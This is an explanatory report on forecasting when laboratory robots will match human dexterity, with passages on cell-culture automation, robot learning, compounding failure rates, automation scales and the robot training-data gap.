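# Forecasting how soon laboratory robots will match human hands

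## Why laboratory experiments still need hands

Laboratory automation means using machines for the physical work of experiments, such as measuring out liquids, moving samples and running instruments. Clinical laboratories took it up in the late 1950s and drug companies were using it on a huge scale by the 1990s, but in most research laboratories people still do the bench work. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, have become good at searching the literature, writing procedures and interpreting results, but they cannot handle the equipment. The manipulation gap is the difference between the laboratory work an AI system can plan and the work robots can carry out without human hands. Roboticists disagree sharply about how soon it will close.

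### One cell-culture session

Cell culture, which means growing cells in dishes or flasks, is a good example of the gap between robots and human hands because it is so ordinary. *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repetitive manual labour. Someone has to feed the cells, inspect them and move them to fresh containers at intervals that depend on how fast they grow. Biologists call this move passaging, and *Expansion Microscopy for Beginners*, a teaching protocol, sets out the steps for HeLa cells, a human cell line kept in laboratories worldwide.

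The session starts when the cells cover about 70% of the growing surface. The biologist warms the liquids to 37 °C and works in a biosafety cabinet, an enclosure with filtered air that keeps stray microbes out. She draws off the old medium (the nutrient liquid), rinses the cells with 2 ml of salt solution, removes the solution, and adds 2 ml of trypsin, an enzyme that loosens the cells from the plastic. She then puts the flask in the incubator for five minutes. Knocking or shaking it to speed up the loosening makes the cells clump. Next she adds 8 ml of fresh medium and gently pipettes the liquid up and down five times to spread the cells through it. She transfers a fifth of the mixture to a new flask with more medium and puts that flask in the incubator.

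Many laboratories do more than this. In *The Effect of Acute and Chronic Thermotherapy*, a study of diabetic muscle cells, the researchers used a microscope to confirm that the cells had come loose, and again to check that fewer than 5% remained behind. *Integrative analysis of anti-breast CancerPotential of metabolites from Pseudomonas frederiksbergensis* adds a spin in a centrifuge and a count by eye. The researcher wipes a gridded glass chamber with alcohol, lays a coverslip on it, lets 50 µl of liquid run in from the edge and counts the cells in four large squares. Multiplying the average per square by 10,000 gives the number of cells per millilitre.

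In an ordinary laboratory the work divides roughly like this:

| Step | Language model | Programmed machine | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose volumes, timings and how far to dilute | Writes the procedure | | |
| Set out materials | Lists them | Warms the liquids | Fetch, unwrap, uncap, arrange |
| Remove medium, rinse, add trypsin | | Meters the volumes | Open and tilt the flask, keep the tip off the cells |
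| Wait, then check that cells are loose | Helps interpret an image | Holds the temperature | Carry the flask, focus the microscope |
| Break up clumps and spin | | Spins the tubes | Pipette gently, balance the tubes, draw off liquid without losing cells |
| Count | Does the arithmetic | Reads a loaded slide | Load the slide |
| Start and store the new flask | Drafts the record | Holds the temperature | Fill, cap, label, carry |

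Robots can take over much of the right-hand column if engineers rebuild the bench around them. *BioMARS* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for passaging. One language-model program writes the procedure from published sources, a second translates it into steps chosen from 11 machine functions, such as "add liquid" and "centrifuge", and a third program checks camera images for mistakes such as a pipette tip that has not attached. A two-armed robot carries out the steps. The system cut the hands-on time for passaging one cell line from about 60 minutes to between 5 and 8, with no significant difference in how well the cells did afterwards.

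The language models also needed help with planning. On 70 cell-culture questions, none averaged above 3 out of 5 without extra checking programs, and one answer about changing the medium included throwing away dishes of living cells. With both checking programs, the best combination consistently scored 5. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their unaided scores are better treated as a lower bound for newer models.

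The physical half of the work is harder to assess. Motorised stations in BioMARS take off the lids and tilt the dishes, so the robot arms don't have to do two jobs that people do without thinking. People still had to step in occasionally over pipetting volumes and centrifuge settings, and Qiu and colleagues concede that the system copes poorly with unexpected deviations. The result is impressive, but it comes from a prepared bench and tells us much less about how the system would perform on an unprepared one.

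### Closed instruments and robot arms

Laboratory machines come in two families. One is the closed instrument, which accepts samples in a standard container and performs one kind of operation inside its own housing. Examples include centrifuges, incubators, plate readers and liquid handlers, which move measured volumes between the small wells of a plastic plate, often 96 or 384, as many times as programmed. The line goes back to 1957, when the chemist Leonard Skeggs brought out the AutoAnalyzer, according to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026). It ran blood samples through a stream of liquid broken up by air bubbles and let one technician do 60 tests an hour.

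Robot arms, the other family, are jointed manipulators with a gripper or tool at the end, similar to the ones in car factories. The Zymate, which the Zymark Corporation introduced about two decades after the AutoAnalyzer, was a two-foot arm that could pipette, pour and press buttons. A common job for an arm today is moving plates from the liquid handler to the incubator, and later to the reader.

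Some machines enclose a robotic arm. *Distributed automated manufacturing of pluripotent stem cell products* describes one, the CompacT SelecT, whose arm handles culture flasks and pours off the old medium. The machine cannot centrifuge, which is the usual way to remove leftover trypsin, so the researchers had the arm pour off most of the enzyme beforehand, leaving only a thin coating on the cells. Adapting the procedure to the machine in this way is reasonable when the procedure will run unchanged for months.

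A laboratory can still need people even when it has many closed instruments and arms to carry things between them. Smith, Wong and colleagues came close to this arrangement in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, an automated facility that runs experiments submitted remotely. Each cart there holds one instrument. An arm moves plates in and out of the instrument, and a track carries them between carts. GPT-5 designed reaction mixtures for making a fluorescent test protein, the machines mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698.

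People still prepared, loaded and unloaded the reagents and supplies. They also tested by hand which stock solutions were forming solids. Even the $422 figure comes from reactions in 2 ml tubes, a format that Smith and colleagues describe as manual in their retests of the leading mixtures. The mixture behind that figure yielded about a tenth as much protein in the plates that the machines handled.

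Much of the remaining manual work exists because the carts move only plates of one standard shape, and other lab supplies come in different shapes. Reagents, for example, arrive in bottles with screw caps, and someone has to transfer them into containers the arm can grip. A fixed sequence of movements also works only while every object is in its programmed position, and a stuck cap or a misplaced tube is enough to stop it.

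Manufacturers also design most laboratory instruments for human users. According to the magazine Nautilus, scientists use 8,000 to 10,000 distinct instruments, and only a few hundred have automated versions. Michelle Lee, who runs the laboratory-robot company Medra AI, told the magazine that an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000. Lee sells robots that operate ordinary instruments, so she has an interest in stressing the difference, but the argument that experiments still need hands doesn't depend on her exact figures.

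In *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research*, Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues (2025) doubt that engineers can simply standardise everything in the laboratory. Manufacturers profit from proprietary standards that keep customers loyal, and new techniques tend to begin on one-off devices, before there is anything to standardise. Procedures in basic research also change often, and setting up a machine for a rare procedure can cost more than the labour it saves.

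### The vocabulary of robots that adapt

The alternative is a robot whose movements depend on what its cameras and other sensors detect at the time. Roboticists call the program or neural network that turns those readings into the next movement a policy. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) treats a policy as a mathematical function that takes a camera image, a written instruction and, optionally, the robot's own joint positions, and outputs an action. One of the tasks that Oikawa and colleagues set, removing the cap from a 500 ml bottle, illustrates most of the other terms.

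One way to get a policy is to train it on demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, often to record such demonstrations. Oikawa and colleagues recorded 15 for each task through a virtual-reality interface. Training from demonstrations alone can require a great many, so developers often start from a robot foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and then used or adapted for many robot tasks.

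A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves the name for models that generate control commands directly. BioMARS is not a VLA by that definition, because its language model only chooses from a set of ready-made functions.

A coding agent, which is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs, used a different method on the same bottle. Oikawa and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex, which wrote robot-control code to find the white cap above the magenta liquid by colour. It then made small test movements to measure how the camera picture shifted when the arm moved. It closed the gripper on nothing three times, changed the arm's orientation, and gripped the cap about 49 minutes after the session began.

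Engineers can also use simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, to train a policy or test a movement without breaking anything. In one of the two laboratories in the study, the agent's program checked each candidate movement for collisions in simulation before the real arm moved.

Much of the disagreement about timing is about transfer, which means success with objects, rooms, robots or tasks that were not in the training data. Oikawa and colleagues trained a VLA on 25 demonstrations from their first laboratory. It removed the cap there but failed in the second laboratory, where the gripper, lighting and cameras were different. The coding agent removed the cap in both. The comparison favours the agent, which had around an hour to adapt in each laboratory, while the VLA was not retrained for the second. The agent also opened an incubator door in the first laboratory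 but gave up on the same task in the second. Other systems find caps hard too. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) reports 55% success at unscrewing a tube cap with two arms.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into written instructions. Researchers need it to follow the word "gently" in the HeLa protocol. Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has operated on hundreds of mouse brains, told Nautilus that "a lot of these things aren't teachable". She said she had struggled to explain to an undergraduate how she decides where to aim.

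Language models can supply some of this tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But explaining why the cells clumped takes a different skill from handling them without clumping. Tacit knowledge is also different from dexterity. A robot arm may lack both, so advice that helps a novice with capable hands may not help the arm turn a cap.

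### Why the date matters

Many judgments about AI and the misuse of biology depend on the person doing the laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the risk, and notes that some experts still see large obstacles for novices in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. The last obstacle partly concerns human skill.

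Capability assessments make the same assumption, that lab work needs a person. A capability assessment is a test or study of what an AI system can do, or help people do, that could cause serious harm. One important kind, the uplift study, compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI model, usually on a harmless stand-in such as growing low-risk bacteria. If the people with the model still fail at the bench, the result is reassuring only as long as the work needs a person. Once a robot can do the same steps, the study has made the wrong comparison, because neither group had the robot. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the distinctive danger comes from systems that combine knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution, rather than from technical knowledge alone.

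Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments already rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Anyone who disagrees with them about the present still needs to estimate how long that barrier will last.

Forecasters can easily get such an estimate wrong by answering a related question instead. Whether robots can do the work is an engineering question, and even claims about that need to be defined precisely. Lee told Nautilus that Medra would switch to humanoid robots in three years. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called that "science fiction". Lee then explained that she had not meant robots that could match every human movement, which she expected in five to ten years. Her two dates are compatible because they refer to different abilities, but a headline could quote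 either one.

Slow adoption is weak evidence that robots cannot do the work, because a laboratory that passages one flask a week has little reason to build a BioMARS, however well it performs. It is even weaker evidence when the concern is misuse, because someone set on causing harm may accept costs that no laboratory manager would.

Access can change independently of both. The operator of a cloud laboratory can inspect an order and refuse it. Oikawa and colleagues have published their code and demonstrations so that a biologist with the right arm and equipment can give tasks to a coding agent without training a neural network. If dexterity first arrives as an expensive installation in a few facilities, their operators will decide who uses it, but software for arms that laboratories already own could spread about as fast as people can download it.

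## What would count as closing the gap

A useful forecast of when the manipulation gap will close has to state how well the robot must work and how unfamiliar the job can be. A laboratory that wants a robot to passage the same cells every week may get one years before a laboratory that wants a robot to carry out any routine protocol.

### Four measures of a laboratory robot

Reliability is how often the robot succeeds, which depends heavily on what counts as success. A gripper that lifts a cap has completed an action, but the biologist needs the cells to be healthy days later. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate counts for actions, valid experiments and confirmed scientific claims. Robot-learning researchers usually report task success, which is closest to counting actions, but counting valid experiments is a better way to measure the manipulation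 gap.

Speed is the time the robot takes compared with a person. Slowness often does no harm, because a robot can work through the night. Ron Alterovitz, a roboticist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, builds a wheeled robot that carries samples to a chemistry instrument. "We're focusing first on correctness and safety," he says in UNC-Chapel Hill's *Robotics work heralds ‘discovery factories’* (2024), with speed to follow. Putting speed second suits many tasks, but in cell culture a slow step can ruin the experiment. Trypsin, for example, damages cells if it stays on much longer than the usual five minutes. The coding agent in WetRobo at first needed 49 minutes to work out how to grip a cap. A robot that slow can't wait until the trypsin is on the cells to start learning about the medium bottle.

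The third measure is transfer, or how well a skill carries over to unfamiliar objects. An average success rate can hide a lack of it. A robot that opens its usual bottle 98 times in 100 and a new brand 40 times in 100 would average 69% across the two.

Breadth is the share of a laboratory's tasks that the robot can do at all, and it is easy to overstate. *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* cites a text-mining study in which 89% of life-science articles featured a manual protocol with an automated alternative. One such protocol was enough for an article to count, so machines may be able to do far less than 89% of the work. Task-by-task ratings, such as those from the research organisation Epoch AI, come closer to measuring breadth, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

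### Three thresholds

A robot passes threshold A when it does a known procedure in the laboratory where engineers set it up. It passes threshold B when it does an unfamiliar routine procedure in a laboratory where it has never worked. It passes threshold C when it does rare, one-off procedures more cheaply than a person. At each threshold, it should succeed about as often as a competent technician and work fast enough not to spoil the samples.

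A robot that can open only one brand of bottle passes A in a laboratory that always buys that brand, but it fails B because other laboratories will have other bottles. It could also fail A later if the supplier redesigns the cap. A robot encounters much more variation in six months of deliveries than in one afternoon, so a fair test of A has to last long enough to include the changes that happen in any working laboratory.

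Human help is harder to deal with. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) uses the word "care" for the tasks people do to maintain and support automated systems. It seems reasonable to allow care between runs, such as stocking and cleaning the robot, but if someone has to straighten a tube halfway through, the procedure still needs hands. Threshold A should therefore mean that nobody touches the experiment between start and finish, and anyone claiming it should also report the minutes of human work before and after. BioMARS comes close on this reading but doesn't pass, because people still had to step in occasionally.

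A claim about A also needs a list of procedures. Leonard Skeggs's AutoAnalyzer arguably passed it for a few blood tests in 1957.

In WetRobo's bottle-cap trials, only the coding agent succeeded in both laboratories. The second laboratory was new to the agent, which meets half of what B requires, but B also requires a whole procedure, and lifting a cap is a single action. The agent's success rates reported by Oikawa and colleagues also exclude the time it spent adapting in each laboratory, because they come from repeated runs after it had succeeded once.

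A new technician also needs time to find the pipettes and learn which incubator door sticks, so B could allow the robot a fixed period, perhaps one working day, as long as it needs no robotics engineer and uses up no one's samples. If engineers swap the bottles and clear the benches before it arrives, they have recreated the robot's old laboratory, and the result belongs under A. People keep moving things in a shared laboratory. UNC-Chapel Hill contrasts laboratories with car factories, where engineers can design the whole environment for the robot.

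Threshold C also takes cost into account. If setting up the robot costs *S* and each run costs *r*, then the cost per run over *N* runs is *S*/*N* + *r*. Setup adds little to each run when there are a hundred of them, but a one-off procedure bears the full *S*. Suppose a person would need three hours at $50 an hour, or $150, to do a procedure once. If the robot costs $20 to run, that leaves $130 for setup, which would buy an hour or two of an engineer's time. Failures raise the cost further, because a robot that succeeds three times in four needs an average of 1.33 runs for each success, and the laboratory also loses the samples from the failed runs.

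A robot could meet C's cost condition without becoming more dexterous if robots got cheaper or wages rose. With teleoperation, a low-paid remote worker controlling an arm in an expensive city might well undercut the local technician. That wouldn't close the gap, because a person would still be doing the handling.

### How small failure rates add up

Passaging a flask of cells takes roughly 30 steps if you count every cap, pipette tip and trip to the incubator. If each of a procedure's *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole procedure succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Cooper, Courtney and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *Accelerating Discovery in Natural Science Laboratories with AI and Robotics* to argue that individual modules need very low failure rates. In their example, a run of 20 operations, each with a 99% success rate, succeeds 82% of the time, so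 roughly one run in five fails.

| Per-step reliability | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| 99% | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 96% | 94% | 90% |

The last row is worked out backwards from the success rate for the whole task. To finish 50 steps nine times in ten, a robot needs a per-step reliability of 0.9 to the power 1/50, or about 99.8%. That allows roughly one failure in 500 steps, and confirming a rate that low takes a great many trials.

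Given the figures in the table, forecasters who track only completed procedures could see almost no progress for years and then a great deal in a short time. A robot that improves from 90% to 95% success per step has halved its failures, but it still rarely finishes a 50-step procedure. A gain of only 0.8 percentage points per step, from 99% to 99.8%, raises the completion rate from 61% to 90%.

Real steps differ in difficulty, so the correct calculation multiplies the reliabilities of the individual steps, and one unreliable step can cause most of the failures. If a procedure combined *BioProVLA-Agent*'s tube-cap step, at 55%, with 49 others at 99.9% each, it would succeed only 52% of the time. Making the other 49 steps perfect would raise that only to 55%.

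### Noticing a failure and trying again

The formula treats every failure as final, which is too harsh. A biologist whose fingers slip on a cap grips it again. Robots often can't recover this way, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that failures a person would correct intuitively may stop an automated workflow.

Suppose a robot completes each step with probability *p*, detects a fraction *d* of its failures, and retries each of those once with the same chance of success. The chance of completing a step rises to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. If *p* is 95% and the robot detects 80% of its failures, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%. The chance of completing 50 steps in a row rises from about 8% to about 55%.

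More retries add little after that. If the robot still detects only four in five failures, even unlimited retries raise the figure to just 59%. If it detected every failure and retried only once, the figure would reach 88%, so better failure detection helps more here than extra retries.

The assumption that a robot can detect four failures in five is plausible, at least for sturdy objects. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to watch a robot's camera images and trigger a prepared recovery when something went wrong. It was tested on a two-armed robot that picked up reels, passed them from one arm to the other and packed them into a tote. The robot had 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, with no false alarms, and 13 of the 15 recoveries worked, so the robot completed 35 trials. It recovered from 72% of its failures, close to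 the 76% in the calculation above.

But this was an industrial packing task, where a robot can pick up a badly gripped reel again. Ajith and colleagues had also trained the monitor on labelled examples of the same task. The result is decent evidence about recovery at threshold A but much weaker evidence about threshold B, where the robot would have to recognise failures in a procedure it had never seen.

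In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced faults such as slipping objects and skipped steps into a simulated chemistry laboratory, then asked models whether a run had failed. Their specialised model was right 90.83% of the time in environments it had seen during training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 52.34%, close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. Newer general models may do better. Using the specialised model to supervise a robot as it worked raised task success by 4 to 16 percentage points.

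### Failures that leave no second chance

Some laboratory mistakes can't be fixed by repeating the step. Recapping a flask more carefully won't remove a microbe that has already got in, and a robot that spills its only sample has nothing left to pipette. If 10 of the 50 steps in the earlier example allow no retry, the chance of finishing falls from 55% to 37%.

Contamination is also hard to notice. A flask may look normal when the robot puts it away and turn cloudy two days later. Even when a result looks odd, the cause may be unclear. Xu and colleagues point out that a change in a measured signal can come from the specimen, from drift in the apparatus or from the measurement itself. They treat diagnosis as an action that uses resources and can change the sample. Counting cells, for example, uses some of them up.

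Accepting a robot's own record that it completed a step is risky. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that every automated action should return evidence that it happened, since a log entry may show only that the software issued a command. The choice of sensor also matters. In one of the WetRobo laboratories, the arm sometimes pushed a bottle without raising the force on its joints past the set limit, so force readings alone would not have revealed the problem. The agent caught it because the bottle had moved in the camera image, and backed the arm off by half a step.

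The other weak assumption is that steps succeed or fail independently, and it can make the simple formula's estimate too high or too low. Often one cause affects a whole run. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all laboratories and succeeds at 90% of steps in the other half. Its average is 95% per step, so the simple formula gives it an 8% chance of completing 50 steps. It would actually finish about half of all runs, nearly all of them in the laboratories where it never fails. It would pass A in many laboratories but still fail B.

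Retries also help less when attempts fail for the same reason. If the gripper is at the wrong angle, a second attempt will probably fail too. The WetRobo agent gripped the cap only after changing the arm's orientation.

Errors can also carry over from one step to the next, which makes the formula overestimate reliability. The UNC robot drives several metres and then has to insert a needle with submillimetre accuracy. A small parking error becomes an injection error unless the robot corrects for it. Engineers who test the injection alone, with the robot already in the right place, will measure a higher reliability than the full sequence achieves.

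### The North Carolina scale

The best-known attempt to grade laboratory automation by how much human help it needs comes from Alterovitz, his student Angelos Angelopoulos and the chemist James Cahoon. The group's project page, UNC-Chapel Hill's *Laboratory Automation*, cites *Transforming science labs into automated factories of discovery* (*Science Robotics*, October 2024) as the source. DeFusco (2024), in *Study*, summarises the five levels for the university. The levels are labelled A1 to A5 and are unrelated to threshold A.

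| Level | What the robots do | What people do | Closest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, assistive | Single tasks, such as liquid handling | Most of the work | Below A |
| A2, partial | Several steps in a row | Set up and supervise | Below A |
| A3, conditional | Whole experimental processes | Step in when something unexpected happens | A, if they rarely need to |
| A4, high | Whole experiments, including setting up equipment and reacting to unusual conditions | Very little | B, if the laboratory and procedure are new to the robot |
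| A5, full | Everything, including maintenance and safety | Nothing | A or B without the care; not necessarily C |

The scale matches the thresholds only loosely because it measures independence from people, while the thresholds also depend on familiarity and cost. A machine could reach A5 by running one procedure in one room for ten years, repairing itself as needed, and still not meet B. But DeFusco adds that high and full automation will require robots that can work across different laboratory environments, which brings A4 closer to B than its definition alone does. No level includes cost, so none corresponds to C.

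Reviewers also apply such scales generously. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* (Mroz, Basford and colleagues, 2025) places the University of Liverpool's mobile robotic chemist at A4. That robot moves around a laboratory and runs experiments, but an A4 rating is not evidence that it could enter an unfamiliar biology laboratory and passage cells.

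*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* puts the Mobile Robot Chemist at level 3 of a different five-level scale, which ranks systems by how much of the scientific method they automate. Level 4 includes Adam and Eve, two "robot scientists" that test hypotheses and revise them based on the results. A system can score highly on this scale with very little dexterity if its experiments suit its machines. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* warns that people often confuse automation with autonomy, and a forecast that cites "level 4" without naming the scale invites this confusion.

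### When the gap stops mattering

The manipulation gap is the difference between the experiments language models can plan and those robots can carry out. It widens if models learn to plan more experiments while robots stay the same, and it closes only when robots can carry out more of what the models plan.

The gap can also stop mattering while robots remain clumsy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether automation should adapt to laboratory processes or the processes should adapt to automation. Biologists who adapt the process can redesign a procedure to avoid the steps that robots do badly. This reduces *n*, the number of steps in the compounding formula, without changing *p*, the chance of success at each step. If *p* is 95%, cutting a procedure from 50 steps to 20 raises its chance of success from 8% to 36%.

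The change applies only to the redesigned procedure. A laboratory that runs one assay all year may never need a robot that passes B, but one that tries something new every week would have to redesign each new procedure, and some procedures may have no simpler version. A capability assessment needs to determine whether a particular procedure still requires a skilled person, and that may change long before robots can match human hands in general.

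## Moravec's paradox and the case for slow progress

Forecasters who expect robots to remain less dexterous than humans for decades usually start from Moravec's paradox, the observation that engineers have found it easier to make computers reason than to make them see and move. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible".

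Moravec compared two groups of skills at one point in history, explained the difference between them, and predicted when it would disappear. In popular use, his paradox has become a broader rule that whatever people find hard is easy for AI, and vice versa.

### What Moravec expected

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot to move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

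Moravec gave two reasons why computers lagged behind people in perception and movement. The first was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these tasks, whereas rational thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The second was a lack of computing power. He estimated that matching a human retina would take a billion calculations a second, about what a leading supercomputer could do at the time, and that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 fell short of people in perception and movement by a factor of a million. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate they would close the gap in forty years.

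Moravec was optimistic, expecting the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. He thought they would run on computers that did a billion operations a second, and would handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook meals. Ordinary phones passed that speed long ago, but robots still can't handle most objects, so something other than raw computing power must have been holding them back.

### The argument from evolution

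People who cite Moravec today usually have this argument in mind:

1. Evolution has spent a very long time optimising the way people sense and move, so engineers will find those skills hard to reproduce.
2. No internet-sized record of handling objects exists for robots to learn from.
3. Dexterity depends on touch, which current training data mostly leave out.
4. Manipulation will therefore keep lagging behind reasoning.

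The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the first premise in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and computers, and many others, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, are hard for both. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind and concentrate on tasks that only people or only machines do well. A sample chosen that way will always show the pattern.

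He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, and he has a good counterexample in computer vision. Sight is ancient, and people once used it to illustrate the paradox. Around 2012, researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors, and object recognition improved dramatically. Most of the scientific ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec published his book.

The age of a skill also predicts the wrong order within robotics. Robots learned to run before they learned to use tweezers. If older skills were harder to engineer, robots should have learned to use tweezers first, because animals ran long before any of them used tools.

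Moravec's paradox does hold up as a warning about human judgment. We handle objects without noticing how we do it, which makes us bad at guessing which physical tasks are difficult. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, includes himself in this. He told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that robots can do acrobatics that people find very hard, but picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult". Anyone estimating how much of a laboratory protocol a robot can do should therefore distrust their sense of which steps are trivial, even when the written instruction is as short as "open the medium".

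### Sprinting and gripping

On 26 August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. According to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026), several runners, including the winner, then crashed into a padded barrier, and staff rushed over with fire extinguishers. The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) reports that the winning time a year earlier was 21.50 seconds.

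This is fast progress on a skill that Moravec listed among the hard ones, but hands may not follow, because a sprinting robot mostly has to control its own body on a flat track. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". Engineers can also modify a robot for a particular race. Lightning, a rival robot from the company Honor, sprinted on legs 10 cm longer than the ones it had used for a half-marathon.

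A robot hand has to handle objects that other people designed, and those objects move in ways that are hard to predict. Skill at running doesn't help a robot with this problem. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot that pushes a bottle across a table. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) reports that the robot pushed the same way with the same force each time, but the bottle always stopped somewhere slightly different, partly because of the table's microscopic texture.

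The Games also tested hands. In a firefighting contest ten days before the record, robots had to identify hazardous materials, close three valves and put out a fire. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that three of the 12 teams competing that Sunday finished. The Tiangong team's robot completed one of the three tasks. Rain and changing light affected the robots' vision, so clumsy hands were only part of the problem. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) describes a dexterous-hand contest closer to bench work, with eight tasks that included weighing powder, prying off bottle caps and picking up beans with tweezers. A laboratory would learn more from a robot's score in that contest than from its 100-metre time.

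In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 manipulation tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. Understanding AI reports that the company's robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. At a 52% success rate, a robot would complete four tasks in a row about 7% of the time.

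### A hundred thousand years of reading

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, argues that robots have nothing comparable. He estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he gives the same figure for text alone.

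A number like that comes from comparing human reading speed with the amount of text used to train a large model. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 131 million words a year. In 100,000 years they would read about 13 trillion words, a plausible size for a large model's training text.

Robots need training recordings that pair video with the robot's own movements. The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of such recordings. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. He intends the figure as a provocation, since he goes on to propose ways to speed up progress.

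The rate has already changed. Developers now report datasets of 500,000 to 1 million hours, or about 57 to 114 years, though many of those hours record human hands rather than robots. That is around 0.1% of the 100,000-year target, but about two of the five tenfold increases that separate one year from 100,000. The gap looks hopeless as a percentage, but counted in tenfold increases it looks like one a well-funded industry could close, so a lot depends on whether the growth continues.

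The argument also depends on whether hours are a meaningful way to compare training data. Reading time reflects how fast people take in words, and there is no reason an hour of reading should teach a language model as much as an hour of towel folding teaches a robot.

It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* uses tokens instead, the small units into which language models divide text. The target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. If a robot records ten camera frames a second and each frame is worth one useful token, reaching the target would take 200 billion seconds, or about 6,300 years. Robots also stand idle and repeat themselves, so It Can Think multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years, not far from Goldberg's figure.

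In the same calculation, a fleet of 1,000 robots cuts the time needed to 70 years. If each year of robot data comes with ten years' worth of simulated data, that falls to seven, and a similar contribution from videos of people brings it to 0.7 years. It Can Think estimates that the project would cost around a billion dollars. The last two steps assume that simulation and video teach a robot different things. The savings don't multiply if, for example, both teach it what a mug looks like and neither teaches it how a wet mug slips.

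The estimate in It Can Think depends most on the assumption that each frame provides one useful token. An image takes up at least hundreds of tokens in practice, but the paper counts only one because successive frames are so similar. If 100 of them were useful, the target would fall from 6,300 years of recording to 63, and the newest datasets would already have reached it. Robots still haven't matched human hands, so either a frame provides far fewer than 100 useful tokens or robots need something other than more data.

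The variety of the training data may well matter. Goldberg reports that package-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while handling more than 100 million packages. Almost none of that data would help a robot remove the cap from a bottle of medium. The table compares the data collections.

| Collection | Approximate years | What a robot learning to use its hands would lack |
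|---|---|---|
| Text and images behind a vision-language model | 100,000 | Any record of movement |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 | Precise finger positions in three dimensions, and forces |
| Recent handling datasets | 57 to 114 | For many of the hours, a robot's own movements |
| Ambi's package sorting | 22 | Variety of tasks |
| Largest teleoperated dataset in Goldberg's editorial | 1 | Quantity |

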